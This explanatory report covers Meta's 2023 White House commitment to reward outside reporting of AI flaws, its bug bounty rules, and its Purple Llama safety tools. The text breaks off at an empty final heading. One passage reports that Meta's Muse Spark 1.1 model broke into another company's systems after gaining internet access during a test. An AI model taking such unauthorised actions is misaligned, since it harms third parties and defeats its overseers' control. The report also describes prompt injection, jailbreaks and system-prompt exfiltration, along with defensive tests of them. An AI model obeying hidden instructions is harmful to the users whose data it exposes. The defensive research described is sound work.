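# Meta's 2023 White House commitment on outside reporting of AI vulnerabilities

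## What Meta promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments about the safety of their products. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and develops the Llama family of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. In the fourth commitment, each company promised to give outsiders an incentive to find and report weaknesses in its AI systems.

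A company can do what the wording requires and still build something that catches few of the problems that matter, so whether Meta kept that promise is two questions. The wording comes first because it is looser than it seems on a quick reading.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists all the commitments under three headings. Under safety, the companies commit to red-teaming (having testers try to make a system fail so that developers can fix the failure) and to sharing information about risks with governments and one another. Under security, they commit to protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) and to encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Under trust, they commit to marking AI-generated audio and images, publishing the capabilities and limits of new models, studying societal risks such as bias, and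 applying AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

### The wording of Commitment 4

Commitment 4 is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". In the first of its two sentences, the companies concede that their systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", which is why they want outsiders to keep looking.

The second sentence states the obligation and gives companies two ways to meet it. Companies may set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage the responsible disclosure of "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or they may "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Responsible disclosure means telling the company about a flaw privately, so that it can fix the flaw before others learn of it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws in a company's products.

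A company that already has a bug bounty, as Meta did, therefore does not need to create anything new. It is less clear whether a company that adds its AI products to an existing bounty must also reward reports of unsafe behaviors. Grammatically, the phrase "unsafe behaviors" belongs only to the first option, and on that reading Meta could add its AI products to its bounty and keep the old rules about which flaws qualify. But requiring rewards for such reports fits the commitment's purpose better. The heading covers "issues" as well as vulnerabilities, and it would be odd if companies could drop the drafters' only example of a weakness by choosing the other option. Nothing else in the document settles the question.

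The White House's fact sheet of the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is looser still. In it, the companies commit to "facilitating" outside discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities, with the stated aim of a "robust reporting mechanism". It mentions neither rewards nor unsafe behaviors. A well-run contact form might satisfy the fact sheet but not Commitment 4, which requires an incentive.

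### Security vulnerabilities and unsafe behavior

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone reach data, accounts or systems that should be closed to them, such as one in a chatbot app that lets a user open another user's private conversations. A model shows unsafe behavior when it produces something harmful that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. A user can talk a chatbot into giving those instructions even when the servers are working as designed and no data has leaked.

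Engineers handle security vulnerabilities and unsafe model behavior differently. A security vulnerability is usually in the code, where an engineer can reproduce it, patch it and close the report. Unsafe behavior comes from the model's learned weights. It may appear on one attempt and not on the next, and retraining tends to make it rarer without removing it. Bug bounties began as rewards for reporting security vulnerabilities, and companies typically set the amount by how much data or control an attacker could gain. If a company adds "AI systems" to such a program and changes nothing else, someone who reports that a model gave bomb instructions may receive no reward.

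Meta's reporting channels separated unsafe model output from security bugs. In its response to the British government before that autumn's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) quoted Commitment 4, including its mention of unsafe behaviors, and then listed the places where people could report problems with Llama 2, its newest language model. Developers could report risky content from the model through a feedback form. Bugs and security concerns went to the company's "whitehat" page, which hosted its bug bounty. People could report general issues with the model in a public code repository and breaches of the license or use policy by email. Users of Meta's own chatbots could flag harmful replies inside the app, where human reviewers would check them and pass the results on for further training. These channels let outsiders report unsafe behavior, but Meta described no reward for doing so, even though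 the purpose of Commitment 4 is to give them an incentive.

In August 2023 Meta submitted a model to a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies. This came closer to the "contests" of the first option, but Meta presented it as part of its red-teaming, not as its answer to Commitment 4.

A further complication, which Commitment 4 did not address, was that Llama 2 had open weights, so anyone could download, run and alter the model. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the announcement in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One of them, Michael Depp, thought outside reporting was generally a great idea, and entirely beneficial where a company runs the model on its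 own servers, because one fix protects every user. With Llama 2, each user would have to patch a separate copy, and a badly handled report could alert attackers to a weakness that remains unfixed. His colleague Paul Scharre pointed out that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online within a day of the release. Reports of ways around a model's safeguards are less useful when people can remove the safeguards that easily.

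### Which models the promise covers

The first option in Commitment 4 applies to "systems within scope", which a clause near the top of the document defines. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, pointed out at the time that a model only as powerful as GPT-4 falls outside the scope.

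The commitment did not cover Llama 2. A covered model had to outperform "currently released models", and these included Llama 2, which Meta had released three days before the announcement. Llama 2 was also well behind GPT-4, as Meta's researchers acknowledged in their paper on the model.

Whether the commitment covers later Llama models depends on the word "current". If it means current in July 2023, a model is covered once it is more powerful than GPT-4 was then. Meta described Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as competitive with GPT-4 and some of its successors, so it is the first Llama model that could plausibly be covered, though it is a borderline case. Meta's leading models since then are covered on this reading. If "current" means current when each model is released, a model must be more powerful than everything else available at the time, and it is hard to name a Llama release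 that clearly was. The first reading seems more natural because the clause ties the frontier to particular products of that summer, and because on the second reading a company whose models always came second would never be covered.

The White House changed the test in September 2023, when eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps Commitment 4 word for word but measures a new model against "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under that test, every new Llama flagship that improved on Meta's previous best would count, even if it was far behind OpenAI's. Meta signed the July text, however, and the September document contains nothing about the first seven companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make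 Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the White House as having modified the scope of the commitments, which could suggest that one standard applies to every company.

In practice, the scope clause may matter less than this implies. The second option, adding AI systems to an existing bounty, doesn't include the words "within scope". Meta also didn't rely on the limit. Its example for Commitment 4 was Llama 2, a model that the White House definition of frontier systems excludes. Meta knew the definition, because its response to the British government limited its promise about protecting unreleased weights to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments".

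### What the text leaves out

The White House said the companies made their commitments "immediately", but Commitment 4 has no deadline for opening a bounty, no minimum reward, no list of flaws that must qualify and no test for when a company has done enough.

Signatories also have no duty to report how they carried out this commitment. Commitment 6 does require them to publish reports on significant new models within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Those publications need not include the number of outside vulnerability reports received or the sums paid for them. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies carried out any of the eight commitments. Fist had asked for something similar in July 2023, a way for companies to prove that they had satisfied particular commitments. He argued that,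 especially in security, there is a big difference between nominally doing something and doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

A company can meet the literal wording of Commitment 4 by adding one AI product to an existing bounty, on whatever terms it likes.

### Why Meta signed

In its response to the British government, Meta wrote that it had joined because the commitments reflected an emerging industry consensus around "the things that we have been building into our products for years". That explanation is consistent with the low bar the commitments set. Meta also called them an important first step and a reasonable balance between present concerns and future risks.

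If Meta is taken at its word, it expected the promise to change little. That isn't improper, and a public promise can still be useful if it makes a company slower to abandon a good practice. But it is then hard to credit the promise with anything Meta did afterwards. Meta had no obligation in 2023 to report on its progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include such a report after, say, six months, partly to establish whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

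### The promise since 2023

The commitments have no fixed end date. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the commitments. The order was a separate measure, which Biden signed three months after the companies made their promises.

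In 2026 the government turned to testing models before release. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would submit their most advanced models for official review. According to TechRadar's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already entered similar arrangements when the White House pressed Meta to do the same, and a Meta spokesperson replied that the company was still working through the details.

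Meta then attended a White House meeting on 4 August where the companies present agreed to the framework, Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta also signed the agreement its spokesperson had mentioned. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and Nolan's sources believed that the framework leaves out open-weight models, the kind Meta is known for. The administration declined to publish the text, and a coalition of advocates objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Under the framework, officials test models that companies choose to submit, which does nothing for an independent researcher who finds a weakness in a Meta product.

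On 29 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also signed. The fullest account of the text, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), describes four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the same four layers.

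Neither account includes a bounty, a prize or any channel for reports from the public. The third layer comes closest, but an auditor works by arrangement with the company, while Commitment 4 is about people who were not hired.

The accord's first layer requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this requirement to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. In Meta's case, according to Nolan, the model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a cybersecurity test because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment. The model then exploited a vulnerability to break into another company's systems. The signatories have assigned auditors and their own staff to catch such behavior.

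According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, so it does not trigger the clause that would end the 2023 commitments, and Meta's promise on outside reporting still stands.

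## How Meta's bug bounty handles reports about its AI

Meta took the second of the two routes in Commitment 4 and added its AI products to its existing bug bounty. The program began in 2011 and was already large before it covered generative AI. By December 2022, it had received more than 170,000 reports, and Meta had paid over $16 million for more than 8,500 of them (Oren, 2022, *Looking Back at Our Bug Bounty Program in 2022*). The largest award that Oren described, $163,000, went to a researcher who found a way to take over Facebook accounts through the phone-number recovery feature.

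### How AI entered the program

In its review of the program's work in 2024, Meta says it opened the bounty to reports about generative AI in 2023, without giving a month. This was probably after it made the White House commitment in July, because Meta announced its assistant, Meta AI, and other consumer chat products that autumn. But Meta doesn't mention the White House in the review, and a company with a bounty of this size would probably have added a major new product to it even without the commitment.

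In 2024 Meta gave researchers more detail about which flaws in its LLMs qualify for the bug bounty. It asked for reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues" and gave the example of training-data extraction, which means getting a model to reveal text or personal data it was trained on. Researchers can do this by finding prompts that make the model repeat passages of its training text, or by model inversion, which means working backward from the model's outputs to the data behind them. Meta doesn't define "integral", but the word presumably refers to problems in the model itself rather than the app around it.

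This extended the bounty to at least one kind of flaw in how a model behaves, because training-data extraction exploits what a model has stored in its learned weights. Extraction differs from a chatbot giving out bomb instructions in the type of harm. It exposes data, and bug bounties have traditionally paid for reports that help protect data.

In November 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it was expanding a pilot to reward research "beyond traditional security vulnerabilities". The pilot is open only to teams Meta has invited, made up of academics and other experienced researchers. They study abuse of Meta's platforms, and Meta gives them tools and help from its engineers. A scheme like this could one day cover unsafe behavior by AI models, but Meta didn't mention AI when it described the pilot.

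The changes that Meta announced in 2026 affect how researchers test but not what Meta pays for. In July, Meta's *FBDL Goes Agentic* (2026) introduced software that lets a researcher's own AI agent set up the dummy users, pages and permissions needed to reproduce a bug. Meta adds 20 percent to an award, up to $500, when a report includes a useful script of this kind. In October it released Zurp, a toolkit that gives researchers and their AI agents background on Meta's systems. No post on Meta's *Bug Bounty blog* up to 1 October announces a change to the AI rules.

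### What qualifies for payment

Meta's bug bounty scope page lists meta.ai, the website of its assistant, as a target alongside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. Meta pays only for reports of a "security bug", which it defines as a vulnerability in its services or infrastructure that creates a security or privacy risk. The same page includes the clause on LLMs, which repeats the 2024 wording about integral privacy or security issues.

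Meta decides how serious a reported risk is and whether to pay for it, based on the likely impact, the number of people exposed, how easy the flaw is to exploit and how good the report is. The minimum award is $500, but a valid report of a very minor flaw may earn nothing. If several people report the same flaw, Meta normally pays only the first. It closes reports that describe ordinary software bugs, suggest new features, concern products outside its control, depend on spam or on tricking people, or fall below its bar for a reward. It can also change or cancel the program at any time.

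Discretion of this sort is common in bug bounties. It is a bigger problem for someone studying AI, who has fewer past awards to go by. The best public guide to what Meta will pay is a set of maximum amounts in Meta's *Payout guidelines*, one group of which evidently concerns generative AI:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum award |
|---|---|
| Access to users' private content | $130,000 |
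| Access to sensitive internal Meta data | $30,000 |
| Triggering privileged or dangerous actions, or modifying sensitive data | $20,000 |
| "Prompt smuggling" | $5,000 |

Meta reduces these amounts when something makes an attack harder or less harmful, and its staff decide the deduction case by case. The top three categories are consequences that would be just as serious in software without AI, whereas prompt smuggling is a way of manipulating a model. The term presumably covers some form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. The maximum payout for prompt smuggling is the same as for revealing who administers a Facebook page.

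Meta offers much larger rewards for flaws in Private Processing, a system that supports AI features in WhatsApp by handling users' data in a sealed computing environment. *WhatsApp Private Processing* lists rewards of up to $300,000 for breaking into the system. Eligible flaws include extracting users' content and turning on AI features for people who have not consented to them. Researchers can test the sealed environment only by invitation. These rewards, too, are for attacks on the computing system and the privacy controls around the AI, and don't cover what the model writes.

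### Legal protection for researchers

Even when a company offers payment, a researcher who fears a lawsuit may never start. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith and within its rules. In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta authorizes security testing of the products in scope under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Meta promises that it will not sue researchers who follow the terms, or report them to the police. The promise also covers copyright claims for getting around technical protections. Meta waives its ordinary terms of service where they conflict with permitted research. If someone else sues the researcher, Meta will make it known that it had authorized the work.

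In return, researchers must use their own accounts or test accounts, or get the account owner's written consent. They must also give Meta "reasonable time" to investigate and deal with a flaw before publishing it. Meta doesn't specify how many days that is.

These terms fit a researcher who probes meta.ai for leaked conversations, but they less clearly protect one who tries to make the assistant produce dangerous instructions. Meta authorizes tests of a product's security and promises not to sue over research behind a report of a "security issue". If Meta doesn't regard a jailbreak as a security issue, that promise may not cover someone testing for one. Meta also says it won't take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its terms, which should reassure most honest researchers, but the terms don't explicitly protect research on unsafe behavior.

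### The four channels for Llama 2

Of the four channels for Llama 2 that Meta listed for the British government in October 2023, only one leads to the bounty.

| Problem | Where Meta directed it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Issues with the model | Public code repository | None described |
| Risky content from the model | Feedback form for developers | None described |
| Bugs and security concerns | Facebook's "whitehat" page | Bug bounty |
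| Breaches of the license or use policy | Email address | None described |

Meta's published contact file for security researchers links the whitehat page to bounty payments. It lists the whitehat reporting form as the place to send vulnerabilities and the bounty site as the policy that applies to them.

Separate channels make sense, since a lawyer may need to look at a breach of the license, while a software engineer can deal with a crash. But the public repository is a poor place to report a serious weakness, because attackers can read it as easily as Meta's staff can. Reports of unsafe behavior naturally go to the feedback form, which is one of the unpaid channels.

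An unpaid report can still improve a model, since Meta uses what people flag in its apps for further training. But the arrangement depends on people who happen to come across a bad answer or will search for one without pay. This is a weakness because finding a reliable way around a model's safeguards can take days of skilled work.

### Three reports under the published rules

If a researcher gets one of Meta's models to reproduce personal data from its training set, the report is eligible because the scope page lists this flaw. The size of the award is much harder to predict, because the list of maximum awards has no entry for training data. Private messages from Meta's users would presumably count as private content, capped at $130,000, and company documents as internal data, capped at $30,000. If the model repeated a newspaper article that anyone can find online, Meta could reasonably decide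 that the risk was too low for any award. Meta doesn't specify how much text a researcher has to extract, or whether text that was already public counts.

The rules of conduct also make this flaw hard to prove. Researchers who come across another person's data by accident must stop any activity that might expose more, tell Meta what they saw and delete it. A single exposed record is usually enough to demonstrate a fault in a website, but a single phone number from a language model may be a coincidence or an invention. A careful researcher would want many examples before concluding that the model had memorized real data. A researcher who collects them could lose the safe harbor, since Meta may treat continued access to other people's data as a sign of bad faith. The terms make no exception for research on models.

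A report that one user can read another's prompts is far simpler. The flaw is in a listed product, it exposes private content, and a researcher can demonstrate it with two test accounts.

Meta has already handled such a report, from Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure. He found that Meta AI's servers didn't check who owned a saved image before returning it, so a logged-in user could retrieve images the assistant had made for other people, along with their prompts. In *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, Sandeep (2025) dates his report to 26 December 2024. Meta put a temporary fix in place 29 days later, on 24 January 2025, and he confirmed the full repair on 24 April. Meta paid him $10,000 and told him it had found no evidence of abuse. TechRadar also reported the award and the January fix.

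The award was less than a tenth of Meta's current $130,000 maximum for access to private content, although that maximum may be newer than the award. Hodkasia considered the flaw critical but also praised Meta's security team for responding promptly. By his account, the bounty worked well, because an outsider found a serious privacy flaw, reported it privately and received a meaningful sum. The case is weaker evidence of how Meta handles problems specific to AI, because the model itself was working normally and the fault was a missing permission check, which could have occurred on any website that stores people's files.

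The third report describes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp*, by the pseudonymous researcher rizi85, quotes a refusal from around the start of 2026 in which Meta's security team wrote that methods of bypassing a model's safeguards "are not eligible for a reward". The scope page does not list jailbreaks among its exclusions, which include spam and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), so a researcher who read only that page might think a jailbreak could earn a reward.

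The message concerned a single report, but Meta worded it as a general rule, and it is consistent with the definition of a security bug. Meta also directed the researcher to a feedback form for Llama's output, much as it had told the British government in 2023 it would. Under that rule, a jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a weapon would earn nothing, but Meta pays up to $7,500 for a report that its video editor ignores the cuts and muting a user has chosen. The video editor bug is a privacy problem, because people may share something they thought they had removed, but it is hard to argue that it is more dangerous than the jailbreak.

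Despite the exclusion, if a manipulated model reveals private data or takes an action it shouldn't, the researcher can claim a bounty for that consequence. Such cases should become more common as companies connect their assistants to real accounts. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, attackers apparently used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta offers up to $130,000 for an account takeover, so anyone who discovered this weakness early had good reason to report it privately. By the time researchers publicized the attacks on X, instructions were already circulating on Telegram. It is unclear whether anyone had reported the problem to the bounty program first.

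### How much Meta pays, and how much of it is for AI

Meta's yearly reviews give the size of the whole bug bounty program. Meta published the reviews with the 2022 and 2025 figures shortly before those years ended.

| Year | Reports received | Reports paid | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Around 10,000 | More than 750 | More than $2 million |
| 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | More than $2.3 million |
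| 2025 | Around 13,000 | Almost 800 | More than $4 million |

Meta paid for roughly 6 to 8 percent of the reports it received in each of these years. The average award rose from about $2,700 in 2022 to about $5,000 in 2025. At one point in 2026, Meta reported that it had awarded $2,021,160 so far that year and $28,028,301 since the program began.

Meta doesn't say in any of these reviews what share of the reports concerned AI. For 2024, it mentions only "several impactful reports" about its generative AI tools. If "several" means fewer than a dozen, those were at most about 2 percent of the reports Meta paid for that year, but Meta may have been counting only the most important ones. Its review of 2025 highlights three findings, two in WhatsApp and one affecting its Quest headsets, and presents none of them as an AI flaw.

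Even an exact number of AI awards would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that Meta's AI products are fairly secure or that researchers see too little money in testing them. A count of reports received and refused would help distinguish these explanations, especially if it showed how many Meta refused because they concerned unsafe behavior. Without that count, outsiders know that Meta offers an incentive, but not how much AI research it has produced.

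### What open weights change

A researcher who tests meta.ai is using Meta's servers and needs Meta's permission. Llama 2 and later Llama models have open weights, so a researcher can test a copy on a private computer, where Meta cannot block access or limit the number of attempts. The license and its list of prohibited uses still apply, but the protection against hacking claims matters much less because the researcher isn't entering anyone else's system.

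Open weights also allow more thorough testing. Researchers with a downloaded copy can examine the model's internal calculations and repeat an experiment on the same version. On a hosted service, they see only the model's answers, and the company may change the model between attempts. Meta made a similar argument to the British government in 2023, saying that thousands of outside contributors help it find potential risks more quickly and work to reduce them.

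That argument holds better for finding weaknesses than for fixing them, because Meta cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. This also undermines responsible disclosure, in which a researcher keeps a flaw secret while the company fixes it, because some copies will stay vulnerable however long the researcher waits.

The bounty appears to cover some flaws that researchers find in downloaded models. Meta lists open source among the bounty's targets, and the clause on training-data extraction refers to Meta's large language models without requiring that they run on its servers. Meta doesn't specify what happens when a flaw affects only the downloadable version and it has nothing of its own to repair.

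Open weights make jailbreak research easier but don't add a reward for it. Many people will do the research anyway, out of curiosity or to publish the results, and Meta may learn from what they publish. But Commitment 4 is about giving outsiders an incentive to report what they find, and freedom to test a model gives them no particular reason to tell Meta. When Meta offers a model only through its own apps, researchers lose that freedom and have to rely on the safe harbor, which may not protect people who test a model's refusals.

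## What the Purple Llama tools do

Purple Llama is a set of free tools that Meta began releasing in December 2023. The tools are for developers who build their own products on open models and need to check or filter what those models produce, while Meta's bounty is for people who find flaws in Meta's products. Meta mentioned the White House commitments when it announced the project, which raises the question of whether the tools count toward Commitment 4.

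Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), dated 7 December, says the project aims to help developers "level the playing field" in releasing generative AI responsibly. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. Meta listed more than 20 partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS, Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces Purple Llama initiative to promote responsible and safe generative AI* (2023), the analyst Andy Thurai called the release "a good first step" and said he would like to see a lot more.

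The first release had two main parts, a filter called Llama Guard and a set of security tests called CyberSecEval. At the time, developers had few agreed-upon ways to test models. "There's no real ground truth," Joseph Spisak, a product director at Meta, said in Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023).

### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a language model that labels messages in a conversation as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe building it from the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, partly to keep running costs low. They took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labeled the prompts and replies. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 examples for training and the rest for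 testing.

The labels cover six categories of risk: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. To check a message, a developer's program sends Llama Guard the list of categories, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and the format for the answer.

In the researchers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells the user to steal one from the zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's harmless question "safe". It labels the reply "unsafe" and, on a second line, gives the code for criminal planning. Llama Guard only labels messages, so the developer decides whether the program withholds the reply. The developer can also use the probability behind the label as a score and set a stricter cutoff for, say, a children's app.

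Developers can replace the six categories with their own. To make this work, the researchers sometimes deleted the relevant category from a training example and changed its label to "safe", so that the model learned to apply only the rules it was given.

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two existing moderation tools, OpenAI's and Perspective, which platforms use to screen online comments. The scores below measure the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flags. The area summarizes both across all cutoffs for flagging a message, and a perfect tool scores 1.

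| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test set is the least informative result. About half the prompts in that set are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 0.48, and the labels follow categories that only Llama Guard had been trained on. OpenAI's tool had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on those prompts. On OpenAI's data, OpenAI's tool scored slightly higher until the researchers gave Llama Guard two to four examples per category, which raised its score to 0.872. ToxicChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots, is the fairest comparison because none of the three tools had been trained on it. Llama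 Guard scored highest there too, but its score was low enough that it could still miss many unsafe messages or raise many false alarms.

The researchers also warned that they had tuned Llama Guard only on English text and that an attacker might be able to manipulate it through prompt injection.

### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval tests whether a model writes insecure code for an innocent programmer and whether it helps someone carry out a cyberattack. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families.

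The first test starts with a detector that uses 189 rules to spot 50 kinds of insecure programming practice in eight languages. The researchers ran it over a large body of open source code to find real examples, such as a C program that calls "strcpy", a function that copies text without checking that it fits. For each example, they gave the model either the ten lines before the insecure one to continue or a written request for code that did the same job. The detector then checked the model's code for insecure practices.

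On average, the models produced insecure code in 30 percent of cases. The true share was probably higher. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 96 percent of the code the detector flagged was insecure, but the detector caught only 79 percent of the insecure code. If that sample is typical, the true share was about 36 percent.

Bhatt and colleagues also concluded that better coding models wrote insecure code more often, and speculated that these models had learned insecure practices more thoroughly from their training data. This finding is weaker than it looks because they measured code quality by how closely a model's output matched the original code, which they had selected because it was insecure. A model that reproduced the original would almost automatically score well on quality and badly on security. Code Llama 34B, which they called the most capable coding model they tested,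 failed only 25 percent of the tests, fewer than average.

For the second test, security professionals wrote sentence fragments, which the researchers combined into requests for help with ten categories of attack technique, such as hiding on a compromised machine or stealing data. A Llama model then reworded the requests for variety, for a total of 1,000 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times. A program counted the obvious refusals, and two of Meta's models judged whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. In a hand check of 465 answers, 94 percent of those this process had marked as helpful to an attacker were helpful, and the process had identified 84 percent of all the helpful answers.

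The models complied with 53 percent of the requests on average (52 percent in another passage of the paper). Many of the requests could have come from someone defending a network, so complying was not always a failure. One fragment begins "As a security analyst", and another asks for a scan of a network's open ports, which is routine work for a defender. Models complied more often with ambiguous requests like these than with requests to hide an intrusion. The Code Llama models complied more often than the general Llama 2 models, possibly because the Code Llama models had received less safety training.

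In the next version, *CyberSecEval 2*, Meta's researchers (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) dealt with part of this problem by adding harmless requests that sound suspicious and counting how often models refused them. Without that count, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about security.

### Prompt injection

The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison, who had coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objected that Meta had nearly ignored it. In a post also titled *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison (2023) found only one mention of prompt injection in Meta's accompanying guide for developers, which described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", a description closer to jailbreaking. He thought prompt injection was far more important than either of CyberSecEval's two subjects, and guessed that Meta had said so little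 about it because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a prompt injection can harm a user who has done nothing wrong. For example, an attacker might send an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages, and an AI assistant that reads the inbox might obey. Llama Guard would probably let that email through, since a request to forward messages doesn't obviously fit any of its six categories.

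In April 2024 Meta's CyberSecEval 2 added tests for 15 prompt injection techniques. In one test, the developer tells the model to keep a key secret, the user tells it to forget those instructions and reveal the key, and a second model checks whether it did. The injections succeeded 26 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model, and Bhatt and colleagues called the problem unsolved. They left out attacks that unfold over several messages or that software refines automatically, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

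Meta also released Prompt Guard, a filter whose documentation correctly distinguishes injections from jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes the current version as two small models, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that label a text "benign" or "malicious". The models can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so developers have to split longer documents.

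LlamaFirewall, which followed in April 2025, combines Prompt Guard 2 with a scanner for insecure code and an experimental check of an AI agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted the agent from its task (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). Meta uses the system in its own products.

Meta doesn't claim that filters are enough. Its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An email assistant with all three could follow instructions hidden in a malicious email and send the inbox to an attacker. If a person has to approve each outgoing message, the hidden instructions may still fool the assistant,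 but the attacker gets nothing unless the person carelessly approves the message. Meta credits Willison's "lethal trifecta" as one inspiration for the rule.

Willison was right about what the launch lacked, and his guess about the reason fits what Meta has written since. The problem remained in 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for an open-weight model released that August, reports a 28.4 percent attack success rate on Siren AgentDojo, a test that appears to derive from a well-known benchmark for prompt injection against agents.

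### The tools in 2026

The 2023 scores are for models and tools that Meta has since replaced. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, checks images as well as text. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, and training the smaller model to classify content.

The third version of CyberSecEval, released in 2024, added prompt injections hidden in images and tests of whether a model can run a personalized phishing campaign and whether it can hack on its own. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) introduced the fourth version, which also measures how well AI helps defenders. One part tests whether a model can repair vulnerable code, and another, developed with the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether it can do the work of a security operations center. Meta now groups the tools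 under the name Llama Protections.

Work on Purple Llama continues, though there are signs that it has slowed. In June 2026 Meta still had the project's code repository open, after archiving those for Llama 3 and Code Llama. According to Exceeds AI, a service that summarizes programmers' work, one contributor added new benchmarks in September 2025, corrected how CyberSecEval averaged its insecure-code results in October, and made only updates to outside software components in January and February 2026. One person's work is weak evidence about the whole project. Another sign of slowing is that Meta's documentation still listed Llama Guard 4 in August 2026, when that model was 16 months old.

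Meta had also shifted its attention to its Muse models. Muse Glimmer was its first open-weight release since Llama 4 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta recommends that developers use it with "additional guardrails" and says it tested the model with filters on prompts and replies, the setup Llama Guard was designed for.

### Whether open tools count toward Commitment 4

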